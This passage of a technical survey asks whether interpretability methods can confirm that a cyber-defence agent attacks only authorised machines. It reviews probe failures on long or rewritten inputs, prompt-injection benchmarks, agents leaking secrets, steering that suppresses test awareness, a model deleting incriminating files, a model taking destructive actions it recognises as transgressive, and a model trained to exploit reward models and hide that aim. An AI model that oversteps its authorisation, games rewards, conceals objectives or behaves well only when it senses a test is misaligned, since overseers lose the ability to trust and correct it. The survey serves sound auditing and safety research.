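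Newer control tasks test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. An equivalent control for target status would shuffle the authorization labels among machines whose names match, and separately among those whose names don't. A probe that relies only on the name would do no better than this control.

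### Deception probes on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have tested probes for deception more widely than probes for target status, and have found that a good score can fall sharply on new kinds of input. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on cases like those in training. On two unfamiliar datasets combined, the best probe reached 0.722.

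The drop came almost entirely from one of the two datasets. In each training pair, the answers were identical, and only the preceding instructions made one honest and the other deceptive. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on the new dataset that worked the same way. In the other dataset, the answer itself determined whether the response was deceptive, and the best score was 0.706. This suggests that the probes had learned a real distinction, but a narrower one than deception in general.

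The study suggests that model size might explain part of the problem, because an earlier Apollo Research probe of a much larger model scored 0.964 on the harder dataset. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) attributes the problem to narrow training data instead. Probes trained on varied writing styles averaged between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from their training data, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. This is good evidence that variety helps, but a new writing style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception.

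*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context. Choosing the best single probe for all types of deception improved the score by 0.032, compared with 0.108 for choosing the best probe for each type. The second figure is optimistic because the probes were chosen with hindsight, but it still suggests that an auditor should train a probe on the specific restriction and kind of work being audited rather than use a general probe for "bad behaviour".

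### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

Cyber misuse is closer to target restrictions. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. The harmless examples included "hard negatives", legitimate security questions that resemble requests for help with attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

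They tested the probes on several types of input that differed from the training data. The table shows four of the detectors, including Gemini itself, prompted to classify the request.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Rewritten attacks missed | False alarms on hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% | 11.41% |
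| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% | 10.07% |
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% | 14.09% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but this didn't help enough. The selected probe instead moves a window of ten tokens along the text and keeps the highest window score. It worked on long prompts without having been trained on any. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.34% of attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much.

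These results affect how an auditor should test persistence, which means that a restriction still holds late in a long task. If a probe can't detect whether a target is permitted after hundreds of steps, the model may have lost track, or the probe may not work on such long inputs. Kramár and colleagues show that a probe can fail almost completely because the input is long.

The last attack column is less encouraging, because the selected probe missed 42.46% of the attacks when Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each one as part of a story. Someone trying to trick an agent into attacking a prohibited machine is likely to use this kind of input.

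Even a perfect misuse probe would detect only that a request concerns an attack, not whether the target is permitted. A hired security tester and an intruder can ask for exactly the same attack, and the difference is whether the target's owner has authorized it.

### Would a sparse autoencoder work better?

A researcher could also train a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and look for components that are active for permitted targets but not prohibited ones, or fit a probe to the components instead of the raw activations. The main advantage is that a person may be able to interpret the components. If the probe gives most of its weight to a component that responds to repeated names, the researcher can suspect that the probe relies on a proxy before testing any conflict cases.

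An autoencoder computes its components from the activation, so they may lose information about target status but can't add any. The autoencoder may also have no component for a property as specific as "this machine is on this owner's list". With few labelled cases, a probe that uses only a handful of components could still generalise better, because it has less opportunity to memorise them.

Both methods can pick up a proxy instead of authorization. If a target's name and its authorization always agree in the labelled data, the researcher can select a component that tracks the name just as easily as a plain probe can find a direction that does. A fair comparison would therefore train both methods on the same data and test both on the same cases where name and authorization conflict.

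### Probes trained on authorization

At least two recent studies have trained probes on agents that break rules about what they may do. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built pairs of tasks that differ in one fact. In one pair, an agent has to bring a company's cloud bill below $5,000 a month, and it could do so by stopping a certain group of machines. The agent may stop them in the authorized version, but in the unauthorized version it learns that another team has reserved them and that it may not stop them. The tools work the same way in both versions.

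The researchers ran four open-weight models on 24 task types and trained a linear probe on activations from just before the agent wrote its command. The positive cases were violations, and the negative cases included other actions and, more importantly, the same action in the authorized version, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting a dangerous command. They also had to balance the random seeds, the numbers that determine each run's random choices, because a probe could also decode the seeds from the activations.

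On new scenarios, the probe's AUROC was 0.985 for distinguishing violations from other actions and 0.916 for distinguishing them from authorized instances of the same action. This is strong evidence that the activations carry information about authorization, at least by the time the agent has finished reasoning. But the text also carried this information, since a simple text classifier scored 0.945 on the second, harder comparison and an LLM that read the agent's reasoning scored 0.949.

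Just after the agent read the deciding fact, the probe predicted later violations poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.580. The AUROC became high once the agent had written out its plan. The probe may therefore have been picking up what the agent had written about permission, which an auditor could read directly. It scored 0.81 on types of rule it had not been trained on, so it generalised only partly.

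Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, studied an agent whose operator had told it never to share a secret, such as a password-like token. Another agent pressed it to reveal the secret for up to 20 rounds. A probe on Qwen3-32B read the activations before each reply and scored 0.98 at picking out the reply that leaked the secret. At a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks. A text classifier trained on the same examples scored 0.96.

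Raghav then tested whether the probe detected the violation or just the coming disclosure. Replacing the rule with one that permitted sharing, while keeping the rest of the conversation, produced a median change of 0.00 in the probe's scores for leaking replies. In new episodes, when the agent had just read the secret, 97% to 100% of disclosures triggered the alarm, whether or not the rule allowed them. At other times, 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones triggered it. This gap may not reflect permission, because nobody was pressing the agent in the permitted cases.

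The difference between the two probes probably comes from their training data. Fayyazi and colleagues trained on examples of the same action with and without authorisation. Raghav trained only on episodes where sharing was forbidden, so learning to distinguish forbidden from permitted sharing would not have improved the probe's score. A probe with a higher AUROC (0.98 compared with 0.916) can therefore be weaker evidence that a model recognises which targets are permitted.

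Neither study used the full two-by-two design. Fayyazi and colleagues vary authorization in their paired tasks while keeping the action fixed, but they don't set authorization against a misleading cue such as a matching name. A probe for the defensive agent would also need cases where the two conflict.

### Who decides the correct label?

To train any of these probes, someone has to label each target, and whether a target is "hostile" or "authorized" depends on facts outside the model. For example, if the owner withdrew permission an hour ago and the model's context doesn't mention it, the model's activations can't reflect the change.

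A model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it is given. If two situations have the same text but the target is permitted in only one of them, the activations are identical, so any probe gives both the same score and can do no better than chance at telling them apart. Fayyazi and colleagues prove this for their tasks and confirm it in their data. For violations that happened before the deciding fact appeared, AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51, where 0.5 is chance.

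A probe can thus at best show whether the model takes a target to be permitted, which may differ from whether it is permitted. This difference matters in practice when someone deceives the agent. Zhang and colleagues, who based their benchmark on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authorization, distinguish the actual scope from the scope the agent perceives, and treat attempts to distort the perceived scope as a separate threat.

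Fayyazi and colleagues tested their probe on AgentDojo, an existing benchmark in which attackers place instructions, signed in the user's name, in documents and other data that the agent reads. At a threshold that gave 10% false alarms, the probe flagged only 7% of the resulting actions in one model and 9% in another. One of the models gave a reason for doubt before only 2% of its actions. These results don't necessarily mean that the probe malfunctioned, because it was trained on agents that had read that an action was forbidden, whereas the agents in this test took the action to be what the user wanted.

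After being refitted on 29 of the benchmark's tasks, the probe separated these actions from harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.92. Refitting makes the probe more useful for flagging such actions, but its results are weaker evidence that the model recognises which targets are permitted, because the new probe might detect traces of planted text in the activations even if the model doesn't treat the instruction as unauthorised.

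Having the relevant text in the context isn't enough either, because the model still has to work out what it implies. Fayyazi and colleagues gave models transcripts of customer-service agents that were about to break a company's policy, and let the models choose the next step. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b broke the policy at 40% of 99 such points, and Gemma-4 at 15%. A probe refitted to these cases found no usable sign that the models took the action to be forbidden. When the researchers added a permission check with the answer that the action was not allowed, neither model broke the policy at any of the 99 points. The models seem to have broken the policy because they didn't recognise that the action was forbidden, rather than because they recognised this and acted anyway.

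Another option is to judge authority outside the model. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) uses a model's internals to locate the instruction guiding its next action. Ordinary software then looks up who supplied that instruction and applies a separate policy, which the operator sets and can change, to determine whether that source has enough authority. For the defensive agent, a similar system could identify the machine the agent is about to attack and check it against the owner's current record. This would be a useful safeguard, but it would not show that the model itself contains the restriction.

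### Information that a model carries but does not use

Even if a probe passes every check so far, including the conflict cases, the agent could still be the name matcher. It has the authorization record in its context, so its activations may encode the machine's authorization status even though it acts on the name. A probe could also pass these checks on the test-aware agent or the exception agent.

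In a study by Fayyazi and colleagues, a probe flagged between 84% and 98% of violations, depending on the model, and between 7% and 14% of the same actions when they were authorized. So in most violations, information that distinguished the unauthorized action was present in the model just before the agent acted. Another probe tested whether the fact that determined authorization could be read at the moment of violation. Its success rate was 94% in Muse-Glimmer-30B but 3% in gpt-oss-20b, which suggests that the same kind of violation can have different causes in different models.

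The model also may not use the direction that a probe finds. Fayyazi and colleagues trained a related probe to predict whether an agent would lie in its report, but pushing the agent's activations along the probe's direction did not make the agent more honest. Two versions of this probe, trained on different halves of the data, had almost perpendicular directions. Many directions can predict the same outcome, and fitting a probe doesn't test whether the rest of the model uses the one it finds.

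A probe can provide evidence that a model recognises which targets are permitted, but not that this recognition controls the model's actions. Even the evidence about recognition is indirect, since a probe can miss a status that the model recognises or find one that the model never uses. To measure control, researchers have to intervene in the activations to change the recognised status and see what happens to the action.

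## Can interventions and circuit analysis show that this recognition decides the action?

The basic experiment for measuring control is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

### Activation patching

Suppose the defensive agent runs twice, and relay-7 is an obstacle to its task both times. The text is identical in both runs except for one entry in the authorization record, which permits an attack on relay-7 in one run and prohibits it in the other. Both versions of the entry should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

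The researcher also needs a measure of how strongly the agent prefers to act. An LLM chooses each token by first computing a score, called a logit, for every possible token. Suppose one token would begin an attack command and another would begin a message declining to attack. The preference for acting, d, is the first token's logit minus the second's. If these are the only two options, the probability of attack is sigmoid(d).

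The researcher saves an activation from the permitted run, at one layer and one token. The prohibited run then starts again with that activation in place of its own, and the model recomputes everything that depends on it. The normalised effect of the patch is

effect = (patched − prohibited) / (permitted − prohibited),

where each word stands for the preference for acting in that run. If the preference is 4.0 when the target is permitted, −3.0 when it is prohibited and 2.6 after the patch, the effect is

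(2.6 − (−3.0)) / (4.0 − (−3.0)) = 5.6 / 7.0 = 0.8.

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means the agent behaves as if it were in the permitted run. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses almost the same formula and notes that scores can fall outside this range. A negative score would mean the patch made the agent less likely to attack than it was without the patch.

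The result of 0.8 shows that changing one activation can move the agent most of the way from declining to attacking, even though the record it is given still prohibits the attack. The probability of attack rises from 5% to 93%.

But the result doesn't show that the attack depends on this activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that patching in the two directions tests different things. Copying the activation from the permitted run into the prohibited one tests whether it is sufficient to produce the attack. Copying from the prohibited run into the permitted one tests whether the permission signal being replaced is necessary. Suppose the agent attacks if either of two components signals permission. Adding the signal to one component can start an attack, but if both components carry the signal, removing it from one won't stop the attack. A target restriction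 requires that the agent attack only with permission, so the test for necessity matters more to the network's owner.

The remaining 0.2 need not come from another component, because effects don't have to add up to 1. A second activation might also score 0.8, for example because it passes on the same information one layer later. The experiment also covers only one machine and one pair of situations.

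Patching is also of little use against the plain name matcher. That agent would attack relay-7 in both runs, so the denominator would be zero, and its behaviour would already have exposed it. Patching is more useful once the agent has passed such a test, because it can show which activations the decision depended on. The researcher can then examine those activations in other situations, including ones too dangerous to let the agent act in.

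### Choosing the measure

The same patch can look stronger or weaker depending on how the researcher scores it. In the example, the normalised effect is 0.8 on logits but 0.95 on probabilities. If the researcher checks only whether the agent's more likely choice has flipped, the patch counts as a complete success.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric changed the results when GPT-2 XL, an older language model, recalled facts. A ratio measuring the prominence of the last token of the fact's subject was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with logit differences. A researcher could therefore draw different conclusions from the same experiment about where the model stores a fact.

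*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends including a measure that is roughly linear in logits, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and obscure them elsewhere. The obscured effects matter for a restriction. Suppose the preference for attacking a prohibited machine is −10, and a patch raises it to −5. The probability of attack rises about 147-fold, from 0.0045% to 0.67%. If the preference in the permitted run is 4.0, the normalised effect is 0.36 on logits but below 0.01 on probabilities. A researcher looking only at the normalised effect on probabilities would dismiss a change that raises the probability of attack well above a bound of ε = 0.0001.

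### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this approach, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out its mathematical theory. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, proposes which of the model's activations correspond to the algorithm's variables, and tests the proposal by swapping activations between situations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that such a swap, called an interchange intervention, is evidence for the algorithm if the model and the algorithm respond to it in the same way.

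For the authorization checker, the algorithm has one variable, A, and the rule "attack if A". The researcher proposes that a particular activation holds A. If so, an agent that receives this activation from another situation should follow the other situation's authorization while everything else stays the same. The rival proposal is that the activation holds N, whether the names match, and that the agent attacks if N. The two proposals make these predictions:

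| Situation the agent is in | Situation the activation comes from | If it holds authorization | If it holds the name match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not authorized, name differs | Authorized, name matches | attacks | attacks |
| Not authorized, name matches | Authorized, name differs | attacks | spares |
| Authorized, name differs | Not authorized, name matches | spares | attacks |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the agent does what the algorithm predicts. If every swap is like the one in the top row, the wrong algorithm can score 100%. Cases where name and authorization conflict are therefore as important here as for probes.

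With large models, researchers usually accept an approximate match. If "attack if A" correctly predicted the agent's action in 95% of swaps, it would be a good summary of the agent, but the other 5% could include attacks that the algorithm rules out.

The accuracy is also only an estimate from a finite number of swaps. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Suppose each intervention provides, on average, D units of evidence against the nearest explanation that would make the claim false, where evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To establish the claim with an error probability of α then takes, on average, at least

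ln(1/α) / D

interventions. For α = 0.05 and D = 0.01, this is about 300. If D is 0, no number is enough, as with behavioural tests in which the matching name always belongs to the authorized machine.

He and colleagues applied this to attention heads, the units that make up an attention step. In seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they replaced the outputs of small sets of heads with those from another prompt and tested whether the model then gave that prompt's answer often enough. They used simple tasks, such as recalling a country's capital. They established 220 of 223 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

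The opposite claim, that no smaller set is enough, took many more interventions to support. Ruling out every individual head in a model took about 1,000, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. A target restriction needs this harder type of claim, that nothing except authorization can make the agent attack. Showing that a particular activation can make the agent attack is easier because one example proves it.

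Researchers often try many sets of attention heads on the same batch of prompts and report those that pass, but some pass by luck. In a study by He and colleagues, this procedure accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

### Refusal has more than one direction

No published experiment of this kind has located a target restriction in a capable agent. The closest mechanism that researchers have studied in detail is chat models' refusal of harmful requests. In 2024, researchers reported that refusal depended on a single direction in activation space. If so, an auditor could have checked that direction alone to learn whether a model was about to refuse.

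He and colleagues tested a version of this claim on the five of their models that refused harmful requests most often. These models refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests, and removing one direction from their activations reduced that to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made them refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. These results show that changing one direction is enough to switch refusal off or on, which is again the type of claim that is easier to establish. Other directions may also matter.

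Other work has found several refusal directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal, with up to five dimensions in all the models it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to angles of about 53 to 66 degrees, and some pairs were almost perpendicular.

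Yet pushing the activations along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a common core of refusal components, and category-specific ones that affect the style of the refusal. Removing directions instead left several refusal components in place. An auditor who found one direction for "do not attack" might therefore have found only one of several real controls.

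Recognising harm is also a separate step from refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have different directions, and they intervened to test whether this was more than a correlation. Pushing activations towards harmfulness could lead to refusal, as it should if the model refuses because it recognises harm. But in a task designed to invert the usual replies, pushing along the harmfulness direction had the opposite effect to pushing along the refusal direction, so the harmfulness direction isn't just another way to make the model refuse.

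For the defensive agent, an auditor would similarly have to look for the recognition that a machine is prohibited and the decision to leave it alone, then test the connection between them. Refusal is also an easier case because developers train it on many examples and a model can often recognise a harmful request from its topic. Recognising whether a machine is prohibited depends on matching it to one entry in a record. The refusal studies also mostly concern chat, not tool calls.

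### Attribution graphs

Patching tests a place the researcher has already chosen. An attribution graph, which diagrams the steps by which a model turned one prompt into one output token, can suggest which places to test. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

The researchers first trained a replacement model in which 30 million "features", similar to the components of a sparse autoencoder, stand in for the small neural networks inside Haiku's layers. For each prompt, they copied Haiku's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output, dropped the weak links and grouped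 features with similar meanings.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed features in Haiku itself. In one example, they asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

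The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku was working out the state and using a shortcut at the same time. The defensive agent could likewise have one path that checks the authorization record and another that goes straight from the matching name to the attack. Whether it is an authorization checker or a name matcher would then depend on which path determines its action when the two lead to different actions.

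### A default refusal that recognition switches off

One of Haiku's circuits is a possible model for how an agent could respect a target restriction. Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it, it replies that it can't find a record of him. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever someone addresses Haiku as an assistant. Features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group.

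A permission gate could work the same way. The agent would refuse to attack by default, and recognising a valid authorization would suppress the refusal. This would be safer than having the agent attack unless it recognises a prohibition, because an agent that overlooked the relevant entry in the record would do nothing.

Interventions supported most of this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave answers that suggested uncertainty. But activating the unknown-name features in the Jordan prompt didn't make Haiku refuse. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

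The circuit can also fail like the name matcher. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named one he didn't write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku refused to answer. So the gate had opened because the name was familiar, which is only a proxy for knowing the answer. Similarly, an agent that has read "relay-7" many times in its task might treat the hospital's relay-7 as authorized.

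Some evidence suggests that the mechanism isn't unique to Haiku. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, reports that other researchers found similar features in a small Google model, and extends the work to Arabic. The model sometimes got facts wrong in Arabic, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, but steering the features still worked. The gate evidently responds to whether the model treats an entity as known, even when its facts about that entity are wrong. An authorization gate would be similarly vulnerable to a false entry planted in the record.

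Recognition can also come too late. Lindsey and colleagues studied a disguised request for instructions to make a weapon. Haiku began to answer, then refused at the start of its next sentence. Once it had written what it was going to explain, the features for that weapon were at about 80% of their level for an open request, but the chance of it switching to a refusal at that point was only about 5%. The researchers suggest that the pull to finish a grammatical sentence was stronger than the pull to refuse. An agent that recognises the problem this late may already have sent the command, whereas a chat model can still stop after one bad sentence.

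Newer models also sometimes act despite recognising that they shouldn't. *Claude Fable 5*, a system card from June 2026, reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them. An auditor who found only this recognition could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model would hold back.

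### How much do the graphs explain?

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The published examples are a biased sample because they are the successes.

The graphs take Haiku's attention patterns as given and don't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. This gap is particularly bad for target restrictions, because an agent that checks the record relies on attention to find the entry for the machine it is dealing with. A graph could include a feature for "authorized" without explaining how the model picked the right entry.

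The graphs also don't show why a feature stayed inactive. For the disguised request, they didn't show why the refusal circuit failed to respond sooner. An investigator would want this kind of explanation after an attack on a prohibited machine.

Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their methods should reduce safety concerns only very modestly, because there is a significant chance that the methods would miss one. Later studies support the view that refusal has a complicated mechanism. In Haiku, features for particular kinds of harm feed into general "harmful request" features, and several dozen features consistently influence refusals.

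### A planner inside a game-playing agent

Researchers have got further with much smaller agents. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Networks with a design called DRC learn to play Sokoban well by trial and error, although nobody programmed them to plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found plans inside such an agent. They probed for concepts that a planner would need, traced how plans formed in the activations, and intervened to confirm that the plans affected the agent's actions. The agent's method closely resembles a search from both ends of a route at once.

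Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Circling gives it more time to compute, and training had rewarded this. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the parts of a Sokoban network that represent paths and extend them.

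A similar result for the defensive agent would be useful. An auditor who could read the agent's plan 50 steps ahead could see that it involved the hospital's server before the agent touched that server. The auditor might also spot indirect harm, such as a plan to shut down the router in front of the server.

But Sokoban has a few fixed rules, and the researchers could guess which concepts to look for. A cyber agent's plan could involve any software on any machine. The Sokoban studies also located the agent's plan but not its reason for choosing it. The defensive agent's plan might avoid the hospital's server because the server is prohibited or because another route is shorter. To find out, a researcher would have to make the route through the server the shorter one and see whether the plan changes.

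### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Interventions are most valuable when a tester can't create the right situation by changing the text. If the test-aware agent recognises every test, changing its activations is another way to find out how it would behave in real use.

The usual method is steering. A researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is in a test, and subtracts one activation from the other to get a direction v. During the test, the researcher replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

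h − αv,

where α sets the strength. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using pairs of prompts that mention either a real user or an AI evaluator.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports results for a production model on 100 scenarios that tempt it to do something wrong. Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of them that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Anthropic then suppressed various directions connected with evaluation awareness, and each one made the model mention tests less often. Misbehaviour rose to as much as 8% or 9% with some directions, but with most it was between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero.

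Any strong disturbance might make a model behave worse, so Anthropic also tried ten random features at the same strength, and none caused misbehaviour. This makes it much more likely that evaluation awareness contributed to the good results.

Steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few percent in a set of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misbehaviour stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time in the sabotage scenarios. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the same interventions, which suggests that later training had improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on noticing a test.

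These results are evidence against Sonnet 4.5 being like the extreme test-aware agent in the earlier example. If it had behaved well only because it recognised tests, and the steering had removed that recognition, it would have misbehaved in nearly every run. But the steering may not have fully removed it. A 9% rate of misbehaviour could come from a model that would misbehave in 9% of real cases, or from one that would misbehave in all of them, if the steering hid the test in only 9% of runs. The fall in mentions of tests doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 didn't mention a test even before the intervention, yet suppressing the direction still led it to delete incriminating files.

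The steering might also have changed something besides evaluation awareness. Anthropic can't rule out that its directions were mixed with directions for ethical behaviour, though the prompts it used don't mention good or bad conduct. The steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning. When the steered model deleted the files, it didn't discuss the deletion, which is unusual for misbehaviour without steering.

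Anthropic repeated the experiment for the system cards of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the later card's finding that suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. The card gives two possible explanations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, including in real use. Mowshowitz says the second explanation shouldn't be difficult to test. He also reports that steering reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested but had much less effect on its unstated awareness.

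Newer models make the problem more pressing. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. None of these experiments measured attacks on prohibited targets, so they show how a target restriction could be tested but not whether one holds. An auditor could run AISI's simulated supply-chain test with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, and report the attack rate alongside the results for random directions.

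### Backup routes

A model can have several routes to the same output. Lindsey and colleagues found different mechanisms working in parallel for almost every prompt they studied. In the Michael Jordan example, one route to "Basketball" goes through features for Jordan, while another promotes the names of sports because the question mentions a sport.

Parallel routes can make an important component look irrelevant. If either of two components is enough to trigger an attack, removing each one separately has no effect, and only removing both shows their effect. Testing combinations takes a lot of compute, since a model with 336 attention heads has 56,280 pairs of heads and over six million sets of three. Heads are also a coarse unit of analysis, because each can have several functions.

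Backup routes that restrain the defensive agent would be welcome, because if one failed, another would remain, but backup routes to an attack are dangerous. Suppose a researcher removes the permission signal from one component, and the agent stops attacking in every case tested. The agent might still have a second route from the matching name to an attack, which is too weak to matter in those cases but strong enough when the instructions are urgent.

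### Patches that create their own effect

Patching can also make an irrelevant activation look important. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. It can happen when a researcher patches only one direction within an activation instead of all of it.

For example, suppose part of an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. The first is 1 when the target is authorized and −1 when it isn't, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 in both cases, though the agent would attack if b were 1. So (a, b) is (1, 0) in the permitted run and (−1, 0) in the prohibited run. The agent's actual decision depends on another part of the model.

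Now the researcher patches along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The component along this direction is 1/√2 in the permitted run and −1/√2 in the prohibited run. Replacing the prohibited run's component with the permitted run's adds 1 to both numbers, so (−1, 0) becomes (0, 1). Because b is now 1, the agent attacks.

The agent never uses the diagonal direction, because b doesn't vary in normal operation. Two tests make it look as if the agent does: a probe along the diagonal separates authorized from unauthorized targets perfectly, and a patch along it changes the action. The researcher can detect the problem by patching both numbers, which gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the action.

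Steering has a related weakness, since it can push activations to values that never occur naturally. In the Gemma experiments, pushing Arabic features to three or more times their normal range made the model produce German, Spanish, Polish and Dutch words. A researcher who steers an agent that hard and sees it attack may learn little about how it behaves without steering.

### Several explanations can fit the same model

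Even careful experiments may not lead to a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour and then interpret it, but several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. The second is to start with an algorithm and look for activations that match it, but several algorithms could pass the tests of causal abstraction on the same network, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

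This doesn't make every explanation equally good, and an auditor may not need a unique one. If two circuits both imply that the agent never attacks without authorization, the auditor doesn't have to choose between them. But if "attack if authorized" and "attack if authorized or urgent" both fit the experiments, the auditor has to test a case where they predict different actions, such as when a machine the agent isn't authorized to attack blocks an urgent task. The auditor can only design such tests for explanations they have thought of.

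Different models can also reach the same behaviour in different ways, so auditing one can't replace auditing another. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks on the same task, and all of them reached 100% accuracy. Ten needed two internal units to carry the answer, 19 needed three and one needed four. Among models from one family that recalled capitals almost perfectly, the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two attention heads, while the smaller and larger models needed three.

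The mechanism can even change within one model. In the second half of one language model's training, the number of attention heads the mechanism needed went from two to three and back to two. A developer that updates a cyber agent would therefore have to repeat the audit, even if the new version scores the same on every behavioural test.

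## How well do audits find hidden objectives, and does that carry over to restrictions?

Activation patching and steering test an explanation that a researcher already has. In an audit for a hidden objective, which is an aim that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose, the auditors suspect a problem but don't yet have an explanation to test. To measure how well such audits work, researchers deliberately train models to have a known flaw, called model organisms, and give them to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. None of the exercises described here involved a target restriction, so their results may not apply to the defensive agent.

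### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which four teams investigated the same flawed model. The flaw concerned reward models, which are AI systems that imitate human ratings. Developers often train a chatbot to give responses that a reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

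Anthropic invented 52 such errors, for instance that reward models rate recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. It trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented all 52 as fact, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours share only that Haiku had learned that reward models rate them highly, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku had acquired a general aim of getting high ratings from reward models. Anthropic then trained it never to admit this aim.

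Three teams received a representative sample of the training data and one received none. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic showed each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

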